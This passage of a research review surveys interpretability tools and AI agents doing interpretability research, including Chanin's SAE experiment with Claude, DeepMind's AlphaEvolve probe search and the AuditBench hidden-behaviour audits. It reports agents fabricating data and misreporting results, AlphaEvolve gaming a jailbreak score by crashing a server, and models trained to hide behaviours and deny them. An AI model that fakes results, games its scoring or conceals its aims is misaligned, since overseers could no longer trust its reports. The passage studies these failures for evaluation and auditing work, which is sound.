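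The team also didn't abandon SAEs completely. Later in 2025 it released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, and all six of the technical paper's authors had also co-authored the negative results. The release is consistent with keeping SAEs as one tool, but it also gave every small group a reason to keep using them. Outside DeepMind, Alibaba released new dictionaries in 2026, and Chanin ended his audit by calling for better SAE benchmarks so that researchers could keep improving the designs.

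This looks more like delay than lock-in. The software didn't prevent a change of method, but for more than a year researchers found it easier to compare SAEs with one another than with anything else. DeepMind's team had money, a leader willing to admit a mistake and other projects to move to, so its choice was much easier than that of a doctoral student halfway through a thesis on SAEs. All this happened before AI agents did much of the work, so it shows how people respond to bad results but not how agents would.

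### Objections to the turn

Some critics think the team gave up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog essay, calls the approach "quietly broken" because it keeps the tools of interpretability but judges them by a performance score. Its advice is "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." If only the score matters, researchers have no particular reason to look inside the model, and a better filter on its outputs might do just as well. A good score also can't show that researchers understand the model. A probe with an AUC of 0.999 detects harmful prompts without showing how the model represents harm, so nobody can say when the probe will fail.

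This objection is strongest for risks that researchers can't yet test. They can collect harmful prompts today, but not examples of a far more capable model hiding a plan. Proxy tasks help only if success on them carries over to such risks, and the drop that SAE probes suffered on unfamiliar prompts shows that success can easily fail to carry over. The ambitious approach has a worse version of this problem, because a team that rejects proxy tasks has even less evidence that its explanations will hold.

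A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen what their theories would change, especially before they had developed them. The commenter also worried about the sense of scarcity that comes from considering only plans that would produce results within ten years.

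Nanda's answer is mainly about time. According to Wiblin's summary of their interview, Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of AI systems before competition pushes companies to deploy models at or above human level. People who think such deployment is several decades away have less reason to accept his conclusion.

The rule of trying simple methods first can also cause lock-in. In Arthur's model, a technology that starts out worse but would improve faster may never get a user. A field that always chose the method with the best current score could likewise miss one that would have become better. DeepMind's rule is less strict because it allows new methods when simple ones fail, but how often they fail depends on the tasks researchers choose. If researchers test only concepts they can already label, a linear probe will usually be good enough, and they will seldom try methods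 meant to find unknown concepts.

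## Reports of AI agents building and improving the tools

The choice of test matters even more when AI agents do the work, because an agent left running overnight needs a score to judge whether its last change helped. In March 2026, David Chanin gave Claude such a score and asked it to improve SAEs. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) describes what Claude found and where it went wrong. Other developers have used AI to design probes, connect models to TransformerLens and repeat published experiments.

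### A test with known features

The score came from SAELens's test with artificial features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, explain how they built its activations from features they chose themselves. Each activation has the form

*x* = *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*,

where *d*₁ is the direction of the first feature, *c*₁ is its strength and *b* is a fixed list of numbers. The standard version has 16,384 features, but each activation has only 768 numbers, so the directions have to overlap. About 34 features are active at a time.

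Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added several complications that make real language hard for SAEs. Two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and never at the same time as a feature for another kind of dog. Some features also tend to appear together, which can lead an SAE to merge them.

The SAEs being tested have 4,096 features, fewer than the model has, because SAEs trained on real models probably also have fewer features than those models. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100, a powerful data-centre GPU.

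The main score, F1, treats each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature closest to it in direction. Precision *P* is the share of the detector's activations that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of the true feature's appearances that the detector detects. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The best SAE design, Matryoshka, scored about 0.88. Logistic-regression probes, which learn from the correct answers, scored 0.974.

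SAEs performed worse than probes even on data that exactly fitted the theory behind SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAE designs are at fault and that researchers should keep improving them. They describe the test as a lower bound, since a design that fails it is unlikely to work on a real model. A design that passes may still fail on a real model. A sceptic could instead decide to spend less time on a method that struggles under ideal conditions.

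### What Claude changed

Chanin ran Claude Opus 4.6 in a loop on a server. On each pass Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE and wrote a report. The instructions were in a text file that included a list of ideas, and Chanin occasionally edited the list while Claude was working. At 20 minutes a run, one GPU can train about 30 SAEs in a ten-hour night.

By morning F1 had risen from 0.88 to 0.95, and within another day it reached 0.97, matching the probes. The SAE's directions also moved closer to the true ones. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin estimates that a dictionary of this size could reach about 0.87 with a perfect encoder.

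Claude didn't think of all the changes itself:

| Change | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|
| Start with many active features and reduce the number during training | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Stop the smaller nested groups in a Matryoshka SAE from influencing one another's training, except through the full dictionary | An option in Chanin's code, and he hinted at it |
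| Correct the encoder's first answer, using a method called LISTA | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
| Give slightly more weight to badly reconstructed examples | Claude, from a paper that used this for another purpose |
| Put the most frequently active features in the smallest nested groups | Chanin, with Claude writing the code |

LISTA impressed Chanin most, because he had never heard of it. An ordinary SAE encoder computes its feature values in one step. Claude's version reconstructs the activation from those values, runs the encoder on the error, adds 0.3 times the result to the original values, and then selects the active features again.

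An invented example shows why this can help. Suppose an activation contains 5 units of "dog", with direction (1, 0), and no "wolf", with direction (0.8, 0.6). Because the directions overlap, the first step gives 5 for "dog" and 4 for "wolf". The reconstruction is then (8.2, 2.4) instead of (5, 0), an error of (−3.2, −2.4). Applying the encoder to that error gives −3.2 for "dog" and −4 for "wolf". Adding 0.3 times these values to the first estimates lowers "dog" to 5 − 0.96 = 4.04 and "wolf" to 4 − 1.2 = 2.8. "Wolf" falls by more, so the SAE is more likely to leave it out.

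One weak correction worked best. Using more than three corrections, or learning the strength instead of fixing it at 0.3, made the SAE reconstruct activations better but match the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had seen the same problem in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their features one after another. These had the best reconstructions of the five designs tested but detected the true features poorly. An agent that judged its work by reconstruction error would have favored changes that made the SAE match the true features less well.

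Claude's ideas were less original than they first seemed. One commenter on Chanin's post said that SAE researchers were already discussing such classical algorithms in 2024. Another pointed out that Llama Scope had also reduced the number of active features during training. Chanin thinks LISTA would be an obvious choice for an expert in both SAEs and older dictionary methods. Claude was useful because it connected Chanin's problem to an existing technique he didn't know.

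That is some evidence against Lin and colleagues' guess that agents were unlikely to borrow ideas from other fields. However, they were thinking of a tool that applies a method from biology to attribution graphs, and classical dictionary learning is much closer to SAEs than biology is to attribution graphs.

### Failures on language models

The improvements have not clearly carried over to language models. LISTA seemed to break on them with the correction strength at 0.3, and at lower strengths Chanin could not distinguish its effect from noise. He thinks sorting features by frequency is almost certainly an improvement, but has not proved it.

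Properly checking one change can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing because it requires several training runs at several levels of sparsity, so checking 30 ideas this way would cost over $30,000. Claude could try ideas freely on artificial data only because each attempt was cheap. SAEBench's scores also often conflict, and in his later audit Chanin advised researchers to stop using two of them.

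Claude also drew conclusions too quickly. In one experiment, a bug stopped the new code from doing anything, and Claude reported that the idea had failed. It found the bug and reran the experiment only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. Such mistakes are easy to miss, since researchers rarely return to an idea that seems to have failed.

Claude also tended to keep building on its first successes and needed prompting to try something different. Chanin suspects that reading its own earlier reports narrowed Claude's choices. He suggests hiding the reports or generating ideas in a separate session.

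Other groups have run into similar problems. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that searched for better image-model designs. It recommends making proposals more varied and reserving some of the budget for ideas that are unlikely to work, though only as hypotheses to test. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from Sakana AI that can clear its agents' accumulated notes at intervals, so that old results don't bias new ideas. An agent that keeps extending whatever worked first is, in effect, repeating the lock-in Arthur described, but within a single project.

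### Luck and overfitting in a long search

In the comments on Chanin's post, a researcher who had worked on *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) objected more broadly that agents can try far more ideas than people, so they are more likely to find one that scores well by chance. The commenter suspected that many reported gains from automated research are noise, and worried that Chanin's experiment had used the evaluation data itself to improve its score.

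Luck in individual runs cannot explain most of Claude's gain from 0.88 to 0.97. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each design five times, the scores for most designs varied too little to see on their chart. Chance is a more plausible explanation for the smallest changes, such as the extra weight on badly reconstructed examples, which Chanin calls very minor.

Overfitting is the more serious concern. Claude tuned everything on one artificial model, with one set of directions, hierarchies and correlations, so changes that helped on that model may not help on others. Chanin agrees that overfitting probably accounts for part of the success, and he plans to build a collection of artificial models with different properties.

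He also argues that automated search is worthwhile even if 90% of its results are noise, provided the rest contain real insights. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much it costs researchers to identify the good results. If checking each idea costs $1,000 and one in ten is a real improvement, finding one would cost about $10,000.

Two weeks earlier, another user had given the same test to a group of Claude agents, which reached an F1 of 0.989, above the probes. The agents found a different method, which estimates whether removing each active feature would make the reconstruction worse and sets the feature to zero if not. This removed about a third of the active features. This user had not tried the method on SAEBench either. The two projects had achieved most of the possible improvement in F1 soon after the benchmark came out, but there was no evidence yet that SAEs had become more useful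 on real models.

### An automated search for better probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind took more precautions when they used AI to design probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini language model. Probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, and training on long prompts raised the cost 22-fold.

AlphaEvolve is a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, guided by the best-scoring versions so far. In one experiment, it started from an attention probe, which takes a weighted average of per-token scores, and tried about 2,500 designs.

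| Probe, trained on short prompts | Overall error | Attacks missed in long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 6.18% | 99% |
| Attention probe, the starting point | 3.53% | 88% |
| Final AlphaEvolve design | 2.53% | 5% |
| Design by the researchers, chosen for further tests | 2.64% | 3% |

The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The difference between the last two designs was not statistically significant, so AlphaEvolve did about as well as the researchers.

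AlphaEvolve also found much the same solution as the researchers. Averaging token scores can hide a short harmful request in a long prompt. If one token out of 1,000 scores 10 and the others score 0, the average is 0.01. AlphaEvolve's designs and the researchers' both use the highest token score, which in this example is 10 however long the prompt is.

Kramár and colleagues used separate data for training, searching and final testing, and chose a different kind of data for the final test. For example, its ordinary prompts were all about coding, a topic absent from the ordinary prompts that guided the search. The final test showed less progress than the search scores had suggested. The researchers attribute a large early improvement to "climbing randomness", because some random starting points happened to score well. To reduce this problem, they trained each candidate several times.

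The search could also exploit mistakes in the scoring. In a related project, AlphaEvolve wrote prompts to get past Gemini's safeguards. Some grew so long that they crashed the server, and these counted as successes because no refusal came back. The researchers then changed the scoring to count a missing response as a failure.

They report that it took a lot of extra work to build a test, run a short search, find out why held-out results lagged behind and start again. Using AI thus saved some work on designing probes but added work on designing tests. Lange and colleagues try to automate test design as well. In their system, one agent drafts the task and another checks that the search and the final evaluation use different data.

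### Adapters that Claude helped to write

AI has also contributed to access tools. Larson, who is building the Claude tool for TransformerLens adapters, hopes eventually to automate the whole job. Since version 3.0 came out in April 2026, the project has accepted a batch of more than 25 new adapters that list Claude Fable 5 as a co-author. It is unclear whether Larson's tool produced them.

The batch covers models for translation, dialogue, code, images and audio, and two more relatives of Mamba. Researchers can use these adapters, like the earlier ones, with or without SAEs.

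Testing so many models also exposed faults in code that every adapter shares. The library had left its wrappers in training mode, so models with dropout, which randomly sets some numbers to zero during training, could give different answers each time they ran. The attention code also assumed that models encode token positions the way Llama does, which changed some of a Baidu model's output scores by up to 13.6. The batch fixed both faults.

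A shortage of hardware limited the checks. Contributors tested many of the adapters only on tiny models, some with random weights, and left testing on the large versions to people with bigger machines. An agent can write an adapter for a model with more than 100 billion weights, but testing it on that model still requires a machine with enough memory to run the model.

TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* describes how contributors should check an adapter. An automatic tool runs the original and wrapped models and compares their activations in four stages. Contributors should try up to five small versions of the model, then read the adapter alongside the original code.

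The guide also warns about tests that prove nothing, such as one that checks that a fake component returns the fake value it was given. The guide doesn't mention AI, but an agent that only has to make its tests pass could easily write such a test.

Maintainers of these libraries have published little about how long they spend reviewing AI-written code. If each adapter took an hour to review, a batch of 25 would take more than three working days. Reviewers may also be unable to see some explanations. A comment in the shared adapter code, shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py*, refers to a file for the full plan to make the tests work for models like Mamba. That file is in a private Claude folder on a developer's computer.

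### Libraries and software written for agents

interp-engine shows how far AI-assisted work on one library can reach, since all of Neuronpedia's services run on it. Lin reports that its speed let the site host larger models and allow more requests. An error could spread just as widely, which makes the comparisons with other libraries especially important. Lin plans to repeat them periodically.

Other developers are making their libraries easier for agents to use. NNsight's package page offers a guide written for AI agents and instructions that users can install in Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Such guidance matters because NNsight has rules that an agent could easily break. For instance, code placed after an open-ended loop over generated tokens never runs.

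These instructions could ease the shortage of example code for neglected methods, which is one cause of entrenchment. A clear guide gives an agent working examples even if the library is new, and writing one takes far less effort than building up years of public code. NNsight's developers haven't published a comparison of agents with and without the guide, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Zach Goldfine's replication software lets users name a paper and a model, then ask Claude Code or Codex to repeat the experiment and submit the results for review. The example request is to replicate *Geometry of Truth*, a paper on how models represent true and false statements, on a Qwen model small enough for a laptop. Goldfine has also drafted a replication of Anthropic's paper on emotion concepts, using six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion weights each.

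More replications would help every approach, because a result that holds in only one model is a poor basis for a safety method. But an agent repeating a published experiment already has the published result, so it may look for bugs only until its own result matches. Lin and colleagues want to compare agents' replications with ones that people have done by hand, which would help reveal this bias.

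### Goodfire's experience with research agents

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of using agents in interpretability research. The company uses agents daily and released some of its agent software with the post, so it has an interest in presenting agents as useful. This makes its account of their failures more persuasive than its list of successes.

Goodfire gives four examples of work by its agent, Scribe. The agent found a genome model's feature for a type of RNA, identified a direction that could help remove memorised data from an image model, steered an image generator between smiles and frowns, and located neurons that help GPT-2 produce the digits of pi. Only the genome example used an SAE. Goodfire had supplied that SAE and sample code, and its researchers had already published the feature Scribe found.

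Goodfire distinguishes agents that build software from agents that run experiments. Software usually has tests that pass or fail, but an experiment has no such test of whether its conclusion is true. Goodfire found that agents tended to be optimistic about their results. Some made up data when a bug stopped them from getting real results. Some described an F1 of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", and others accepted a suspicious accuracy of 100% as a breakthrough.

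To catch these errors, the company uses a second agent as a critic, during the experiment or afterwards. In one case, GPT-5 found a mistake in an experiment written by Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but Claude Opus 4.6 still misread a bug as a negative result in Chanin's experiment.

Human checking remained the main bottleneck. Goodfire argues that unchecked software is worse than unchecked experiments, because people can ignore a dubious result but cannot easily work on a program they don't understand. This suggests that shared libraries need more careful review than individual studies. But a library usually has better automatic tests, so a reviewer has less to check manually.

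### Whether cheap scores favour dictionaries

In all these cases, people chose the task, and the available score affected how long an agent could work without help. Chanin credits his results partly to clear numbers and fast runs, and doubts that Claude would have done as well with language models and SAEBench. Kramár and colleagues likewise recommend using automated search on safety problems where researchers can measure success with one or more numbers.

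| Task | How an agent can check its work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs on artificial data | Known features, in about 20 minutes | May not carry over to language models |
| SAEs on language models | SAEBench | Noisy scores and over $1,000 for a proper check |
| Probes | Errors on labelled prompts | May fail on prompts of a different kind |
| Model adapters | Comparison with the original model | Large models need expensive hardware |
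| Replications | Agreement with the published result | The agent knows what to expect |
| Open-ended discovery | No reliable automatic check | False breakthroughs |

Dictionaries have an advantage over probes here because their benchmarks are public and ready to use. Anyone with a GPU can copy Chanin's instructions and start the same day. Google DeepMind's main probe tests included user traffic that outsiders cannot obtain, although Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on public data. Sakana AI's researchers made SAEs one of the tasks for their agents, with SAEBench as the starting point, which the entrenchment hypothesis would predict.

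Other tools could have the same advantage as dictionaries. Probes are easier to score than SAEs because labelled prompts provide correct answers for a real language model, whereas SAE researchers had to build an artificial model to get them. Agents could design probes to score well on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. Weightpedia defines a good explanation as a short function that predicts when a weight matters, and that definition could also be turned into a score. A funder who wanted agents to work on neglected methods could pay for tests like these.

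Some programmes would still lose out, because nobody has a good automatic measure of whether researchers understand a model or would notice an unexpected form of deception. A poor measure could do harm, since agents would find ways to raise the score without improving understanding, much as AlphaEvolve raised its score by crashing the server. If agents mainly improve what researchers can score, the ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer models could fall behind SAEs and probes.

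### Gaps in self-selected reports

People are more likely to write about agents that succeed than about agents that fail. Even Chanin, who is frank about Claude's faults, doesn't list the many ideas that failed. So these reports can't show how often agents succeed or how much compute a typical success takes.

Chanin also didn't measure what he could have achieved himself in the same two days, or what an ordinary automatic search over settings would have found. A commenter noted that a similar experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy seemed mostly to adjust settings. Lin doesn't estimate how many hours he spent directing and checking the AI's work on interp-engine, so it is unknown how much labour the AI saved.

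These cases also don't show that agents changed anyone's choice of method. Chanin already specialised in SAEs, the probe researchers already worked on monitoring, and Larson already maintained an access library. Each used AI to do more of the same work. Finding out whether AI labour shifts effort towards dictionaries would require counting it across many projects. Contributions to public code often list the AI system as a co-author, so as a first attempt, researchers could compare the number of such contributions to SAELens, TransformerLens and NNsight each month. They would miss contributions where the developer left out the AI's name.

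## Tests of AI agents that do interpretability research

Controlled tests can address whether better tools make agents better at research, because researchers can give the same agent different tools and score every result the same way. Counting contributions to public code would show where agents' effort goes, but not whether better tools improve their research.

### The same audit with different tools

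In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder method that showed it good denials or a stricter one that also penalised confessions. They trained one model for each combination of behaviour, source and method, making 56 in total.

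The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target model in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The auditor made 16 attempts at each target model in each set-up.

Some of the tools were black-box, which means they use only the model's input and output text. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own answer. With text completion, the target continues plain text that has no chat format. Each of these tools also had an automated version, in which a second language model writes up to 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results. White-box tools read or change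 the model's activations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |

SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of target. The best white-box tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and a steering vector derived from confessions. Each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On models trained on documents and then given the milder training, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. On models that had the stricter training, the tools averaged between 3 and 4 points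 below chat.

An SAE clearly helped the agent with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. It did better still with activation oracles (14 of 16) and automated prefilling (15 of 16).

The most useful software for this task was a program that writes varied prompts. It needed neither a dictionary nor an access library, and it would have helped a team that audits models more than any of the interpretability tools tested.

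The comparison was somewhat unfair to the white-box tools. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle each returned a fixed report on 50 general prompts, so the agent could not run them on a prompt of its own. One of the 14 behaviours appears only when the user works at Anthropic, and general prompts may never activate the relevant features. The agent could give hints to the automated black-box tools, which tried new inputs each time. The SAE had also been trained on the original Llama model, not the altered versions.

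Text completion had an advantage on the half of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents, because a model that continues plain text may reproduce its training documents. Automated text completion succeeded in over 80% of attempts on those models. On the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and received the stricter training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which kind of target is most like a future model that hides its aims.

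### When a good tool does not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent, by showing its output to a language model and asking what the hidden behaviour was. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered the simple text-completion tool, the agent never used it, even though it was useful. Agents that could prefill the target's response often chose opening words the target would probably have written anyway.

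Other tools distracted the agents. Steering models towards honesty often produced false admissions of faults, which the agent then spent its time investigating. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with only chat, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries.

Agents also failed to guess correctly from the evidence they had. One model they investigated cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE returned features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

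This gap is between how a tool performs when tested alone and how it performs when an agent uses it. No people took part, so it doesn't show whether tools that work for people also work for agents. The closest evidence comes from an earlier auditing game, in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a different model. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same targets, with and without the same tool. An agent can start afresh 16 times, but a person who has learned a model's secret can't audit it again, so the comparison would be expensive because each repeat would need new people.

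Raw output from the white-box tools was too long and noisy for the agent, so Sheshadri and colleagues filtered it over several rounds. For the SAE, they discarded features about low-level syntax, then any point in the text where the active features had no common theme. AI agents could do much of this work for any method. But a method that nobody has adapted will look useless in such a test, even if it would have been the best once adapted. A developer who has agents adapt only the SAE tool could therefore get a result that misleadingly favours SAEs.

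The test still shows how agents can make large comparisons practical. It covered 13 set-ups and 56 models, with 16 attempts for each combination, for a total of 11,648 audits, far more than human teams could do. This supports the broad-benefit prediction that cheap labour makes fair comparisons easier, though here the result was unfavourable to dictionaries.

### Searching a dictionary for a concept

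*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared agents while keeping the tools fixed. In each of the 20 tasks, the agent is given a concept, such as Portuguese or earnings reports, and a layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. It has to search a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 features for the one that best represents the concept. The agent writes its own test texts, and its only research tool either lists the features most active on those texts or measures features that the agent names.

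Three scores compare the feature each agent chooses with a baseline set of expert features. The activation score measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from other texts. It is 100 × (2 × AUC − 1), so random guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 100.

The rank score compares how prominent the two features are. It is 100 × 2*e*/(*a* + *e*), where *e* and *a* are the average positions of the expert's and the agent's features among all features active on texts about the concept. The agent scores 100 if its feature has the same average position as the expert's.

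To compute the steering score, Tan and colleagues steer the model with the feature while it answers unrelated questions. A language model then rates how strongly the concept appears in the answers, from 0 to 4. The score is this rating minus the higher of the ratings for no steering and for steering in a random direction, as a percentage of 4.

| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
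| Expert features | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, the lowest of ten | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The first three agents' scores are too close to tell apart, since their averages varied by up to about two points between runs. All ten agents are well behind the expert features on rank and steering, but much closer on activation.

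The comparison probably overstates how far agents are behind people. The agents could not test steering before submitting a feature, so they had to choose a steering direction from activations alone. For most tasks, the people who picked the expert features had also checked them on the evaluation texts, which the agents never saw. Tan and colleagues reply that the expert features are a fixed reference point and were not tuned to compete.

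The rank score also penalises good features for differing from the expert's. On Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature with an average position of about 643, while the expert's was 13, so Sol's rank score was 100 × 26/656, or about 4. Yet Sol's feature separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's, scoring 88.8 against 85.0. A researcher who wanted to detect or produce Portuguese could have used either feature. Without the rank score, Sol's average over all tasks would be 60.1, close to Kimi K3's 61.6, and the expert features would still be well ahead at 78.3.

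The agents more often misjudged evidence than failed to find it. Claude Opus 5 selected the expert's feature in 25 of its 60 investigations, but in another 27 it tested that feature and then chose a different one. In one Portuguese investigation, it chose a feature that was more active on its own English control text (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81). GLM-5.2, looking for a feature that responds to descriptions of symptoms, chose one with an activation of 70.25 on a medical history that contained none, and treated this activation as negligible in its report.

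Opus 5 was more careful when searching for a cat feature. One candidate had an activation of 33 on a sentence about a cat, but Opus 5 also tried "Copycat killer", which gave 44, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 25. It concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat", so it picked the expert's feature instead. Making more requests didn't help much by itself. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the most requests of any agent and came sixth, while Kimi K3 made relatively few.

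The main results do not include a simple automatic baseline, such as a short script that scores every feature on a few dozen labelled texts and picks the one that best separates the labels. Wu and colleagues chose features in roughly this way in one of their AxBench tests. Until someone runs such a script on these 20 tasks, it will be unclear how much the agents' reasoning adds.

### Explaining features, with and without a dictionary

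*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system that finds features and explains them. Its agents can use TransformerLens and SAELens.

The system finds features by running groups of prompts, such as texts in different languages, and recording how active each feature is on each prompt. It uses a statistical test to select features more active on one group than on the others, correcting for testing thousands of features at once. It drops features with small differences, and a language model then discards those that don't seem to fit the concept. For Hebrew and Arabic together, this left 6 of 3,394 candidates.

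To explain a feature, an agent proposes a description, writes some texts that should activate the feature and others that should not, measures the activations and revises the description. It repeats this up to four times. For one feature, the usual single-step method had produced a label about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responds to informal French.

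Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked each single-step description against the revised ones on seven measures. A revised description came first for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini.

These figures are weaker evidence for revision than they look, because each feature had one single-step description and four revisions. If all five were equally good and unrelated, a revision would come first 80% of the time. Revisions of the same description tend to resemble one another, which lowers the rate expected by chance, so some of the improvement may be real. Comparing the single-step description with only the final revision, on new texts, would show whether revision improves the descriptions.

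The procedure is cheap, at about $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini, compared with $0.0002 for a single step. Explaining all 131,072 features in one dictionary this way would cost about $800.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also ran the same search without an SAE, on the neurons of one of OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. They used 100 prompts for each of 16 kinds of Python code. OpenAI's researchers had already spent about a day manually identifying four neurons in the first layer that help the model close quotation marks. The system found two of the four in under two minutes. It missed one because that neuron responds to both single and double quotation marks, so it doesn't distinguish between the groups of prompts. It missed the other because that neuron's role shows up at a point in the model that the system didn't measure.

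The choice of prompts helped, since two of the 16 groups were single-quoted and double-quoted strings. Still, the result suggests that software written to find and explain SAE features can work on neurons with almost no change. If Cammarata is right that neurons are already readable, AI labour spent on such software would not be wasted.

### Checking what agents report

Goodfire found that its agents were too optimistic about their own results, so somebody has to check them. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent to do this for interpretability research. It reads the plan, the code and the report, and it asks three questions:

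- Coherence: do the code and results support the conclusions, and did the researcher follow the plan?
- Reproducibility: does the code run, and does a fresh attempt give the same results?
- Generalisability: do the findings hold on another model or on new data?

The agent that repeats the experiment cannot see the original report, so it has no known result to match. A separate agent compares the results.

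Bai and colleagues tested the system on 30 projects. Agents produced 20 of them, half replicating known results and half working on open questions, and people wrote the other 10. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Code that didn't run was a common cause of failure in both agent and human projects, so the results do not show that agents are less reliable than human researchers.

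In one replication, a research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's scores and the full model's. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 each time it repeated the work. The research agent had understated the result by using only some of the examples, and a reader could not have detected the error from its report.

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers found, and 51 that they missed. It agreed with the reviewers on over 80% of checks. When Bai and colleagues let it read the materials but not run code, agreement fell to about 45%, below the 50% expected from random guessing on a pass-or-fail question. Reviewing only what an agent writes about its work is therefore a poor safeguard.

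The failure rates are probably somewhat too high. MechEvalAgent assessed each project three times, and a check counted as failed if it failed in any of the three assessments. If sound work had a 10% chance of failing by mistake each time, it would have a 27% chance of being marked as a failure. The human reviewers were three of the paper's own authors, and each project had only one of them as a reviewer.

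An agent can also give a correct answer without having done the research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) covers tests that compare an agent's explanation of a circuit with the published one. Few circuits have been studied thoroughly, and a language model's training data may include descriptions of them. GPT-2 Small, for example, uses one of these circuits to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Claude did not mention recognising this task while analysing it. According to the paper, memorised answers are easy to overlook unless researchers test for them.

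Scoring only the final answer can also hide good work. The agent in that study tested its ideas on new prompts and revised them. The baseline, a language model that answered in one step, could not do this, but it gets the same score as the agent if both reach the published explanation.

Tests with invented secrets avoid this problem only until somebody publishes the secrets. *AuditBench* lists its 14 behaviours and allows an agent ten guesses. An agent that had memorised the list could guess ten behaviours without investigating and be right on 10/14 (71%) of the models, which is higher than any real tool scored in the test. Developers can prevent this by keeping some targets private.

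A language model scanned 11,060 transcripts of the audits for behaviour that nobody had planted. It found that some targets were adding an invented user message to the end of their answers. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to a mistake in the benchmark's training data for the stricter method, corrected it and reran the experiments.

### Which tests leave the method open

Developers who train or adjust agents to do well on a test will also teach them the methods that the test requires.

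| Test | What the agent has to produce | Whether it needs a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | The number of one SAE feature | Yes |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | A feature or neuron and a description of it | No, but most of the experiments used one |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ten guesses at a hidden behaviour | No |
| Bai and colleagues | A research project with working code | No |

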